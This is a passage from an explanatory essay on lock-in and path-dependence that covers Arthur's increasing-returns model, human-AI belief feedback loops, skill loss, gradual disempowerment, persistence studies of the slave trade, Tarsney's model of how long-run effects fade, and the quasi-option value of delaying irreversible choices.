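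Escaping lock-in requires a larger subsidy after each sale of A. Just after A passes the threshold, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 units would persuade the next of B's supporters to buy B. Once A leads by 1,000 sales, the subsidy would have to exceed 90 units. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset, although that is when the government is least likely to know which technology deserves support. The published version of Arthur's article adds that lock-in can become more likely when buyers choose A because they expect others to.

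The model leaves out several ways to avoid or escape lock-in. Its buyers choose once, cannot wait and cannot bargain with one another. If further adoption stops adding benefits, both technologies can survive. The model therefore fits a company that rebuilds all its procedures around one AI system better than it fits someone who can try three chatbots in an afternoon.

### When the easier way of working gets worse

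In Arthur's model a technology's users benefit as more people join them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, changes the formula to allow for the opposite. If n people hand their work to AI with little checking, the payoff to each is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n,

where P is the quality of the results and C is the effort they take. The first term replaces the buyer's fixed preference. Hila expects quality to fall once many people delegate, because errors spread and people become worse at noticing them. (The formula has quality falling from the first user onwards, but the text allows it to rise for a while.)

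This could trap people. Suppose a careful analyst produces a report of quality 90 in ten hours, or 9 points per hour. Delegating the report to AI gives quality 80 in two hours, or 40 points per hour. If delegation then becomes so common that quality falls to 30, she still gets 15 points per hour by delegating, not counting the benefit of doing what others do. Every analyst might prefer that all of them check their work, but each does better by checking less. An analyst who holds out may lose her clients to faster colleagues.

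The result depends on dividing quality by effort, so halving the effort counts as much as doubling the quality. That may be reasonable for routine emails, but not for designing a bridge. The trap is most plausible where mistakes do little harm, or where the harm falls on someone other than the person delegating.

Hila presents no data and does not claim that the trap is permanent. Undetected errors could accumulate until delegation stopped being attractive. A minority of users might remain careful, and employers or regulators could require people to disclose their use of AI and submit to audits.

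### Beliefs that circulate between people and AI

Language models learn from what people write and which answers they prefer, and people learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop could eventually make a population confident in a false belief and hard to persuade otherwise.

In one mathematical model, an AI and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity by taking repeated measurements, each with its own random error. The users tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs and announces the result, and the users update their beliefs in response. Everyone mistakenly treats everyone else's belief as independent evidence. A user's measurement influences the AI's answer, she takes that answer as confirmation, and the AI then treats her increased confidence as further evidence.

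How much this double counting matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, one unit of the AI's confidence returns to it as

100 × λ₁ × λ₂

units. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units return, so the echo fades and everyone eventually learns the true value. If both are 0.11, 1.21 units return and the echo grows by 21 percent on each round trip. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that when more than one unit returns, the probability that the estimates converge on the true value is zero.

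However, the final belief may be only slightly wrong. It is a weighted average of all the measurements, with the early ones counting most, and if many people make independent errors, the errors largely cancel out. The danger is greater if people share a bias at the start, or if the facts later change and nobody can take in the new evidence.

The threshold may also be harder to reach than it looks. With millions of users, even tiny weights would exceed it, but as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and AI systems that learn from sources other than people, which would also work against the echo.

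The researchers next ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model stood in for people. They gave the copies opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert but had access only to the others' opinions. On all four questions, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On one question, the average rose from close to 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Since every participant was the same model, their agreement may also reflect that model's tendencies.

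The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, grouping related concepts into clusters and small clusters into larger ones. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

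Their measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. Suppose the tree has a million concepts and this cluster always contains a thousand, a thousandth of the tree. The diversity score is then

(log 1,000,000 − log 1,000) / log 1,000,000 = 0.5.

A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are identical.

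By this measure, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On three dates, the website switched to a newer version of one of these models, and the trend in diversity turned downwards each time. This result is more suggestive than the overall trends. Most outside influences change gradually, so an abrupt change on such a date might be an effect of the new version. Most alternative measures also showed these downturns, though not always with statistical significance, and one turned upwards at one date.

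The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for differences between users and for the passage of time. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures they tried, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, and the effects, if real, are small. On those two measures, each version change was associated with a fall of about 0.14 standard deviations of the variation that the regression left unexplained. The fall was about 0.12 on the main measure and smaller on the other three.

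The falls may also have nothing to do with beliefs. The measure records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so two users who argued opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike. A new version might also change what people ask because it is better at some tasks, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the falls occurred, and they recommend randomised experiments.

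In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that training, notation, peer review and funding keep scientists working within frameworks they might not choose if they were starting afresh. One example is the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who in 1894 proposed a theory of how wings produce lift. The Cambridge establishment dismissed it, but researchers in Göttingen developed a similar theory, which the British eventually accepted. The case shows that an academic community can resist a good idea for decades, but that a rival community can keep the idea alive. A single AI adviser that everyone consulted would be more worrying, partly because there might be no rival community to develop the ideas it dismissed.

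### Lost skills and lost influence

In Arthur's model, the losing technology remains as good as it was, and people could return to it if enough of them moved together. But when the alternative is human skill, it can decay. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, use "AI lock-in" to mean dependence so heavy that people lose skills and can no longer manage well without AI. They argue that it is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations, and that service failures or geopolitical conflict could make its effects much worse. Their case relies on detailed scenarios, which can show how the damage might spread but not how likely it is.

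A company that replaces its bookkeepers with AI can probably hire them back the next month. After thirty years it would have to train new ones, and most of the people who could teach them would have retired. Going back would be harder by then, although nobody decided that it should be. The difficulty still has a rough limit, because people could relearn bookkeeping from books within a few years. They would not have those years if the AI failed suddenly, so lost skills are a more obvious danger in an emergency than over centuries.

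One remedy is to decide in advance which skills people should keep. In Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston suggests that these should include checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose power even if AI never seizes it. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions can function without most people and have less reason to respond to what people want. People might then find it harder to recover the influence they have lost.

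People can lose influence over society without anyone intending it. A company automates to keep up with its competitors, and a government automates to provide services more cheaply. Losing influence in one part of society can also weaken people's position in another. Workers who lose their wages have less money to support a political campaign, for example, and AI-generated media may influence what the campaign's audience believes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", because it would extend to the institutions people would need to reverse it.

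One reason to doubt this is that governments already respond to many people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners, for example, are a powerful group in many democracies because they vote. But the soldiers, police and officials in those countries are human and mostly accept the results of elections, so we can't infer from pensioners whether voting would still give people power if AI did those jobs too.

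Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow or reverse the process, as if people would not resist their own decline. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and, more recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely to him.

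His term "social singularity" means an upheaval that begins before AI has transformed society, because people expect that it will. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, they might force governments to restrict AI and so make the forecast false.

This is a good reason to distrust any scenario that simply extends present trends, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He and Kulveit and colleagues may disagree mainly about timing. Strikes and mutinies are powerful while employers need workers and governments need soldiers. People who resist early can use this power to obtain lasting legal protection, but if the decline is slow enough that they resist only after AI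 has replaced them, they may have little left to withhold.

### Publishing a model's weights

Some steps are irreversible as soon as someone takes them. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can later restrict the model or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download and copy them. The developer can still remove the file from its website, but it cannot delete other people's copies or even find out how many there are.

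Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing its weights. Each developer will probably decide against it, but the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If one does, other people have to live with the result although they had no part in the decision.

An irreversible step need not have bad or lasting effects. Published weights protect users from a company that raises its prices, changes its model or goes out of business, which reduces a form of dependence that worries Kim and colleagues. Better models may make the published one obsolete within a few years, and the remaining copies would then hardly matter. The effects could last much longer if someone used the model to do permanent damage, or if publication determined which companies and standards later developers built on. Jedlička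 counts the choice between open and closed release among the early decisions that may influence AI development in this way.

### From costly to permanent

The evidence for unchosen lock-in covers much shorter periods than the arguments about the far future do. WildChat covers about a year, and its results are ambiguous even for that period. Some technological standards have lasted for generations, but the most durable ones are often harmless. Arthur mentions that some early clocks ran anticlockwise, a design that died out after about 1550. Clocks have turned the other way ever since, probably because nobody would gain much by changing them. When an arrangement does serious harm, people have a reason to end it even if doing so is very difficult or expensive.

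A cost that rises for a few years becomes a permanent barrier only if it keeps growing faster than people's ability to pay it. Suppose that undoing some dependence on AI would cost 10 percent of a country's annual income. If the cost rises by 5 percent a year and income by 2 percent, after about 80 years the cost would equal the country's entire annual income. If income grows faster than the cost, undoing the dependence becomes more affordable every year. None of the studies measures these rates over decades, and a new technology could change both.

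Habits, beliefs and dependencies that nobody chose could also become permanent without growing ever harder to reverse, if they lasted until somebody deliberately used AI to entrench an institution. If its founders had learned their opinions from the same few AI systems, or if most people had already lost their influence over governments, the institution could preserve that situation long after the original causes had disappeared. A few decades of drift would then be enough, if they came just before the institution took power.

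## Whether early choices have lasting and foreseeable effects

Most of what people do makes no difference after a few generations, or none that anyone could have predicted. MacAskill's argument requires some events of this century to be exceptions, in that they could easily go differently, their effects will last about as long as civilisation, and we can recognise in advance whether those effects are good or bad. He relies mostly on arguments about technology that does not exist yet, but historians and economists have studied similar questions over much shorter periods.

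### Could slavery have survived?

MacAskill's main example of a moral change that might not have happened is the abolition of slavery. In an Asterisk review of his book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, Kelsey Piper summarises his argument that a particular political campaign ended mass slavery, largely by turning the British navy against the slave trade, and that economic change had not made this inevitable. If the campaign had failed, slavery could have continued until equally determined people found an equally favourable political climate, which Piper thinks might have taken decades or even centuries.

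MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign against the slave trade to the American Revolution. After losing the colonies, Britons had a new reason to prove their country's moral worth, and opposing the trade was a way to do it. The best-known rival account is Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, declining profits cannot explain the timing of the ban, but slavery might still have become unprofitable, or politically impossible, some decades later.

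How contingent abolition was depends on the period we consider. Suppose that after a failed campaign, another had a 1 percent chance of succeeding each year. Slavery would then have had a 61 percent chance of lasting another 50 years, but only a 9 percent chance of lasting 240 years, until about the middle of this century. If the yearly chance had been 0.2 percent, those chances would have been 90 and 62 percent. Historians can say a good deal about whether the campaign of the 1780s might have failed, but much less about how soon another would have succeeded.

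Piper calls abolition an astonishing humanitarian triumph but doubts that it counts as a longtermist achievement on MacAskill's own terms, because its clearest benefits went to people already enslaved and their children and grandchildren. Abolition would affect the far future only if slavery would otherwise have survived until something made values permanent. If AI makes values permanent around 2050, delaying abolition by 240 years would have been as bad for the far future as delaying it by a million.

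### Would different societies reach the same values anyway?

Abolition might also have been inevitable in the long run because slavery is wrong and people would eventually have realised it. More generally, if reflection leads most societies to similar values, early choices about values will make little difference in the end.

Slavery is now illegal almost everywhere, but this is weaker evidence of moral convergence than it seems, because the countries that banned it did not reach that conclusion independently. Britain pressed other governments to sign treaties against the slave trade and sent warships to enforce them, and European empires imposed their laws on much of the world. Countries that copy another country, or yield to it, add little evidence of convergence. Societies that reached the same moral view without any contact with one another would provide better evidence, but few such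 societies remain.

Future societies may converge in their views more easily than past ones because they will have more time and better advice. However, they may also be able to modify their own minds directly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the views people end up with could then depend on the first changes they make. Suppose two friends disagree about how much loyalty they owe their families. One makes herself a little more loyal, the other becomes a little more impartial, and each uses the altered outlook to choose the next change. Even if they reflect with equal care, they could move steadily further apart.

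Probable convergence in values makes early choices less important, but not negligible. Someone who is 80 percent confident that all surviving societies will reach the same values should still think that early influence matters in the other 20 percent of cases, so its expected value falls by a factor of five. That value would be negligible only if convergence were almost certain and occurred before anyone with fixed opinions gained permanent control.

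### Is society unusually malleable now?

MacAskill compares history to cooling glass and gives ancient China as an example. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, philosophies competed and any of several could have prevailed. By the time of the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, changing Chinese culture had become much harder. He thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools.

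In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how malleable a society is, which makes it hard to tell whether ours is unusually malleable. Elsewhere in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a single, homogeneous global culture, which sounds more like a society that has already begun to lose its malleability. In a Pólya urn, malleability can be measured exactly by how far the next draw moves the expected final share. Nobody has a comparable measure for a society, because nobody knows the rule by which societies change.

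Schliesser also offers a different explanation of what happened in China. Perhaps many philosophies flourished because no empire could suppress them. Historians call the same era the Warring States period, and he notes that Renaissance Italy was likewise both inventive and divided among warring powers. If he is right, rigidity comes from political institutions, and anyone who fears it should study the institutions that prevent empires and sustain diversity. Schliesser complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause instead. Writing, for example, preserved old ideas but also let people express far more new ones.

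This is a good criticism of the 2022 book, but it applies less to MacAskill's later work. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats the concentration of power as a source of lock-in in its own right and says, like Schliesser, that competition between countries has been an important cause of change. MacAskill and Schliesser still disagree about how likely such a concentration is. Schliesser notes that *AGI and Lock-in* imagines most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a permanent institution, and he thinks it utopian to expect this while climate change puts them under growing strain. MacAskill now relies more on one country pulling far ahead of the others, or on defence becoming so much easier than attack that borders stop moving, and neither requires world peace.

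Schliesser also objects on moral grounds. Most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest, and Schliesser suggests that this should make people wary of wanting any lock-in. He adds that nobody has authorised longtermists to legislate for humanity. These objections have little bearing on whether lock-in will happen.

### The slave trade and mistrust today

Even if an event could have gone otherwise, its effects may fade. Economists who study persistence look for places where effects have lasted. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade trust other people less today.

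History gives reasons to expect this. Slavers at first took most of their captives in wars and raids, but later many people kidnapped or tricked their neighbours and sold them. In the 1840s a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Relatives or friends had sold almost a fifth of them. Parents who taught their children to trust nobody may have protected them in such conditions.

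Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey that asked more than 21,000 people in 17 sub-Saharan countries how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and other people, from "not at all" (0) to "a lot" (3). They used historical records of about 100,000 slaves of known ethnic origin to estimate how many people slavers had taken from each ethnic group, relative to the size of its territory. They then compared people within the same country, adjusting for age, sex, education, occupation, religion, living conditions and the ethnic mix of the district.

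People from heavily raided groups were less trusting on all five measures, and the difference was largest for trust in neighbours. With each standard deviation increase in a group's exposure to the slave trade, its members' trust in their neighbours was on average about 0.15 points lower on the scale from 0 to 3. This is a moderate difference between groups, but the slave trade accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in trust in neighbours among individuals.

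Slavers might have taken more people from groups that were already mistrustful, so Nunn and Wantchekon estimated the effect again using distance from the coast, which affected how many people slavers took but should not otherwise have affected trust. The result was similar. In Africa, people whose groups lived further from the sea are more trusting, while in Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable slave trade, they found no significant relationship. Among people who live away from their group's historical home, ancestry mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they live, which suggests that families passed on much of the mistrust.

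The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that studies of this kind are as conclusive as they look. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and many other ways, so two maps can match by chance. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random maps in which nearby points had similar values. Standard methods often found a highly significant relationship between the two maps, with significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude.

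Nunn and Wantchekon's survey covers 185 ethnic groups. Suppose neighbouring groups are so alike that these amount to only 20 independent cases. The standard error would then be about three times as large as reported (the square root of 185/20). In their main result, the ratio of the effect to its standard error would fall from 4.7, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation, to about 1.5, which makes chance quite plausible.

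In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In a later paper, Kelly (2021) compared the historical explanations in 20 studies with artificial noise that had the same geographical pattern, and few of the explanations did much better than the noise.

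Nunn and Wantchekon anticipated part of this problem. They recalculated their margins of error using a method devised by the econometrician Timothy Conley, which allowed for similarities between places up to five degrees (roughly 550 kilometres) apart, and the margins hardly changed. Their comparisons with Asia and Europe, and between ancestry and place of residence, also make a purely accidental match less likely. But similarities can extend much further than 550 kilometres, and Conley and Kelly (2024) argue in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that persistence studies may not correct for them adequately. They propose a new procedure with two further tests, one of which replaces the historical cause with random noise. Some effects of the slave trade on trust probably survive, because much other evidence points the same way, but their size is uncertain.

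Even a perfectly reliable result would not show that the effect is permanent. Nunn and Wantchekon say that African societies may have settled into a lasting state in which mistrust and weak institutions reinforce each other, or that the effects of a shock lasting more than 400 years may not have worn off after one century. They cite a study of Germany, which found that 45 years of division left East Germans more favourable to government intervention than West Germans and predicted that the difference would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

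The 2005 survey covers a single year, so we cannot tell from it how quickly the effect on trust fades, or whether it fades at all. If the effect halves every century, less than a thousandth of it will remain after 1,000 years. If it halves every thousand years, half will remain after 1,000 years and about a thousandth after 10,000. If it is permanent, all of it will remain. Almost any other evidence we could collect within a lifetime would also be compatible with all three possibilities.

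### How effects wash out

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out how much depends on the rate at which effects disappear. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state, such as having a civilisation rather than none, or good political institutions rather than bad ones. An attempt matters only until something happens that would produce the same state whether or not the attempt had succeeded. A later war might destroy the good institutions, or a later reform might have introduced them anyway. Similarly, abolition would have lost its long-run significance if another campaign would soon have succeeded had the first one failed.

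Let r be the expected number of such cancelling events per year. If r is constant, the probability that an effect survives for t years is

exp(−rt).

If 0.1 percent of the remaining effects of early choices disappear each year, about 37 percent survive 1,000 years and about 0.005 percent survive 10,000. If only one in a million disappears each year, 99 percent survive 10,000 years and 37 percent survive a million.

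Tarsney then compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Spent on public health in poor countries, the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Spent on preventing human extinction, it slightly raises the probability that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, when his calculation begins. The expected value of the second option is

p × ∫ [v + w × n(t)] × exp(−rt) dt,

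where p is the increase in probability, v the value that civilisation produces on Earth each year, w the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) the number of stars settled by time t.

He chooses cautious figures. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 600,000 units a year, roughly the value of the world's present population living reasonably happy lives.

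If humanity never leaves Earth, n(t) is zero and the calculation reduces to

p × v / r = 0.000000012 / r.

Preventing extinction is then the better use of the money only if r, the rate of cancelling events, is below 0.000000012 a year, or about one every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold very demanding because the annual chance that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth and replace us may exceed it.

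The result changes if people settle the stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars at first grows with the cube of time. An effect that lasts ten times as long then reaches a thousand times as many stars and benefits each for ten times as long. Cutting the rate r by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the value by about 10,000. The threshold rises to 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. At 0.1 percent a year, public health does almost 3,000 times more good than preventing extinction, while at 0.001 percent, preventing extinction does about 33,000 times more good.

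Nobody knows which rate is right, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours the long-term option, because that option would be enormously valuable if the rate were very low. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that we settle the stars and, if we do settle them, only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one in a million or less. Those unlikely cases alone are worth about 47 units. But the argument then depends on very small probabilities of astronomical gains, and Tarsney thinks people may reasonably hesitate to base decisions on them. Someone with less cautious estimates of p and of the chance of settlement could rely on them less.

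For MacAskill's purposes, Tarsney's most important conclusion is that r, the rate at which later events cancel the effects of an early choice, differs between kinds of effect. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes in values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if they fail to make them now.

### Can the past tell us the rate?

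Historical evidence cannot show that the rate r is as low as the argument requires. At Tarsney's threshold of 0.000135, a tradition would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving for 22,000 years. To be reasonably confident that r was lower, we would need to watch a tradition survive for at least that long, but written records go back only about 5,000 years. For the threshold that applies if humanity stays on Earth, we would need to watch for 250 million years.

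We could instead combine the records of many traditions, for example ten that have each lasted 2,200 years. But we would have to include the ones that failed, and books about lasting influence mostly describe successes. Piper asks what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but came to hold very different values. The American founders wrote a constitution that still governs a superpower, while French politicians adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799.

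MacAskill accepts that almost everything has changed in the past, but replies that past rates of change will no longer apply if new technology removes the usual causes. He adds that people will probably try to use the technology this way, since attempts to entrench an ideology are common in history. His examples include the medieval crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and the persecutions under Mary I and Elizabeth I in England.

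These examples show that the desire for lock-in is common but has rarely led to anything permanent. Mary burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, and within a few years Elizabeth was executing Catholics. The crusade had a more lasting effect, since Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350 and has not recovered. But the crusade destroyed a set of beliefs, which seems to be much easier than preserving one.

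Early choices could have lasting effects despite a long record of instability, because AI may change the causes of that instability. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the rate of events that cancel such effects stays at 0.1 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance that AI reduces it almost to zero. An effect then has about a 10 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years, because nearly every effect survives in the stable case and almost none survive otherwise. Using the average rate of 0.09 percent would wrongly put the chance at about one in 8,000. Tarsney points out in a note that when we are unsure of the rate, the chance of survival into the distant future depends mostly on the lowest rates we take seriously.

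An effect also has to survive until stability arrives, but if 0.1 percent of effects disappear each year, 95 percent would last the next 50 years. Whether an effect persists therefore depends mostly on how likely societies are to become extremely stable soon, and on whether that stability would preserve the effect. A world government that permanently enforced peace, for instance, might preserve its founders' views on war but not their views on education. The past 5,000 years provide little evidence on either question. MacAskill's reply shows that past instability does not refute him, but his conclusion still depends on untested arguments about technology.

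The case for focusing only on preventing extinction also depends on future stability. If every century brings a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about ten centuries. Eliminating the risk for one century would then save, on average, a tenth of ten centuries, or one century. If the risk is 1 percent, it would save a hundredth of a hundred centuries, which is the same. Preventing extinction is worth vastly more than this only if the risk later falls and stays low. Many longtermists believe it will, and that we live in a brief "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad argued against that belief in 2022. If he is right, saving humanity this century might matter little in the very long run, because something else would probably destroy it later.

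### Telling good effects from bad ones

It is difficult to find an action whose effects are both lasting and good, though trivial lasting effects are easy to produce. Tarsney notes that anyone could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years.

He thinks ignorance is a much greater obstacle than lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the exact chances of every possible result of anything she did could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. We don't know enough to write such a book. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Nobody has a comparable collection of forecasts for more than a century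 ahead.

Philosophers call this difficulty "cluelessness", and Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it in a 2016 paper. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly changes the timing of many people's days, and so perhaps which children they later conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but driving on might just as easily have led to a tyrant's birth, so the possibilities cancel and the driver can ignore them. In the harder form, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and we have no sensible way of weighing them, so treating the two sides as equal would be as arbitrary as any other estimate.

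Many of the changes that MacAskill discusses seem to be of the harder kind. If people stop ageing, those in power may keep their opinions forever, which could end moral progress. But people who lived for thousands of years would have more time to learn from their mistakes, and more reason to care about the distant future. MacAskill argues in detail that such a change would have lasting effects, but says much less about whether they would be good.

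His case is strongest for world dictatorship. One concern is the kind of person likely to seek such power. He also points out that groups with different moral views can often reach a compromise that gives each most of what it wants, whereas a dictator has no need to compromise. There seem to be more reasons to expect a dictator to make the future worse than better, even without knowing who the dictator would be, though a dictator might turn out to be wise and generous.

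Comparing American and Chinese dominance is harder, and MacAskill does not say which would be better. The winner's system of government might later change, so which country wins matters mainly because it affects what sort of government the world ends up with.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone values a democratic future at 40 percent of the best feasible future and an authoritarian one at 20 percent. She thinks the world has a 60 percent chance of being democratic in the long run if the United States wins, because an American government with such power might not stay democratic, and a 20 percent chance if China wins. A US victory is then worth 32 percent of the best feasible future and a Chinese victory 24 percent. The 8-point difference still favours a US victory, but it is less than half the 20-point difference between the two systems of government.

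She might still be wrong to help that side win. Suppose faster AI development would raise the chance of an American victory from 50 to 55 percent, a gain worth 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points. If it also raised the risk of an AI takeover by more than about one and a half percentage points, and a takeover left a future worth nothing, it would do more harm than good. Few people can estimate that risk to within a percentage point. So even if MacAskill is right that people should be willing to compare the two outcomes, ranking them is often not enough to decide what to do.

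### How much will this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, a figure he presents as his own judgement. When he published it in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 90 percent chance of AGI by 2100. If the variance would barely fall without AGI, the two figures imply that the arrival of AGI would reduce it by about 37 percent.

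To see how large this is, suppose that the value of the future has a standard deviation of 30 points, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. If the century accounts for a third of the variance, a well-informed observer's estimate of the future's value would typically move by

30 × √(1/3) ≈ 17 points

between now and 2100. If it accounts for only 1 percent of the variance, the estimate would still move by about 3 points. MacAskill could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 and the century would remain extremely important, as long as people today could foresee and influence part of the movement.

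His view that human extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of the reduction depends more on how good he expects the future to be without those disasters than on how likely they are. His illustrative figures are an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. If we assume for simplicity that every future is either perfect or worthless, learning whether humanity survives would remove only about 2 percent of the variance, since most surviving futures would be worthless anyway. If we instead expected surviving futures to be worth 80 percent of the best, the same news would remove 44 percent.

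Another assumption is that AGI will change society as quickly and deeply as MacAskill expects. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreement about this depends more on people's views of how technology has changed history than on technical facts about AI. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 or earlier, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". People who expect transformative AI soon have much better evidence than coal statistics. But to estimate how much of the distant future this century will settle, they also have to predict how societies will respond, and it isn't obvious that they can do this better than Adams could.

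## How irreversibility changes a decision under uncertainty

People who cannot predict the long-run effects of an irreversible step may still have to choose between taking it now and waiting until they know more. Economists first analysed this choice for wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered what to do when nobody knows how much future generations will value such land. A government that preserves a forest this year can still build there next year, but it cannot get the forest back once it has built. If people may learn in the meantime what the forest is worth, that is a reason to wait, because building early gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result the same year.

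Economists call the value of keeping the chance to learn before making an irreversible choice "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. It does not depend on disliking risk, so someone who cares only about the average result should still count it. The EA Forum post *Option value* contrasts it with an older idea, from the economist Burton Weisbrod, that applies only to people who dislike risk.

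### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a permanent treaty that AI systems would enforce. It thinks the treaty has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 40 percent chance of being worth −100. Signing now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

The government could instead wait a year, at a cost of 10 units, and find out whether the treaty was a good one. It would then sign a good treaty and refuse a bad one, so waiting is worth

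0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

Signing now is better than never signing, but waiting is better still. If the government learned nothing during the year, it would face the same gamble 10 units poorer, so waiting would be worth only 10 and it should sign now. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning (50) and without it (10), or 40 units. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that, in all-or-nothing choices like this one, quasi-option value can never exceed the value of the information. The less a government can learn by waiting, the weaker this reason for delay.

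Waiting can be the better choice even if the research is imperfect. If a year's research gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 30 units. Research that was right less than 70 percent of the time would not justify the delay. The government must also be willing to act on what it learns. Even with perfect research, signing now would be better if the government had less than a 25 percent chance of heeding bad news, because after the delay it would usually sign a bad treaty anyway.

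If the government could cancel the treaty, it would have less reason to wait. Suppose it could sign now, learn the truth within the year and cancel a bad treaty before it did any harm. Signing would then be better than waiting as long as cancelling cost less than 25 units.

In this example the government learns the truth whether or not it signs. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. But some things can be learned only by trying them. If the treaty's value were one of them, waiting would teach the government nothing, and the best choice might be a temporary treaty. A temporary treaty that cost 15 units and revealed the truth would be worth 45, compared with 20 for signing permanently at once.

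### Where the result fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Many decisions are less simple. For example, a government can develop only part of a forest, and developing the second half may bring less benefit than developing the first. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found cases of this kind in which the prospect of learning more seemed to make people keep fewer options open.

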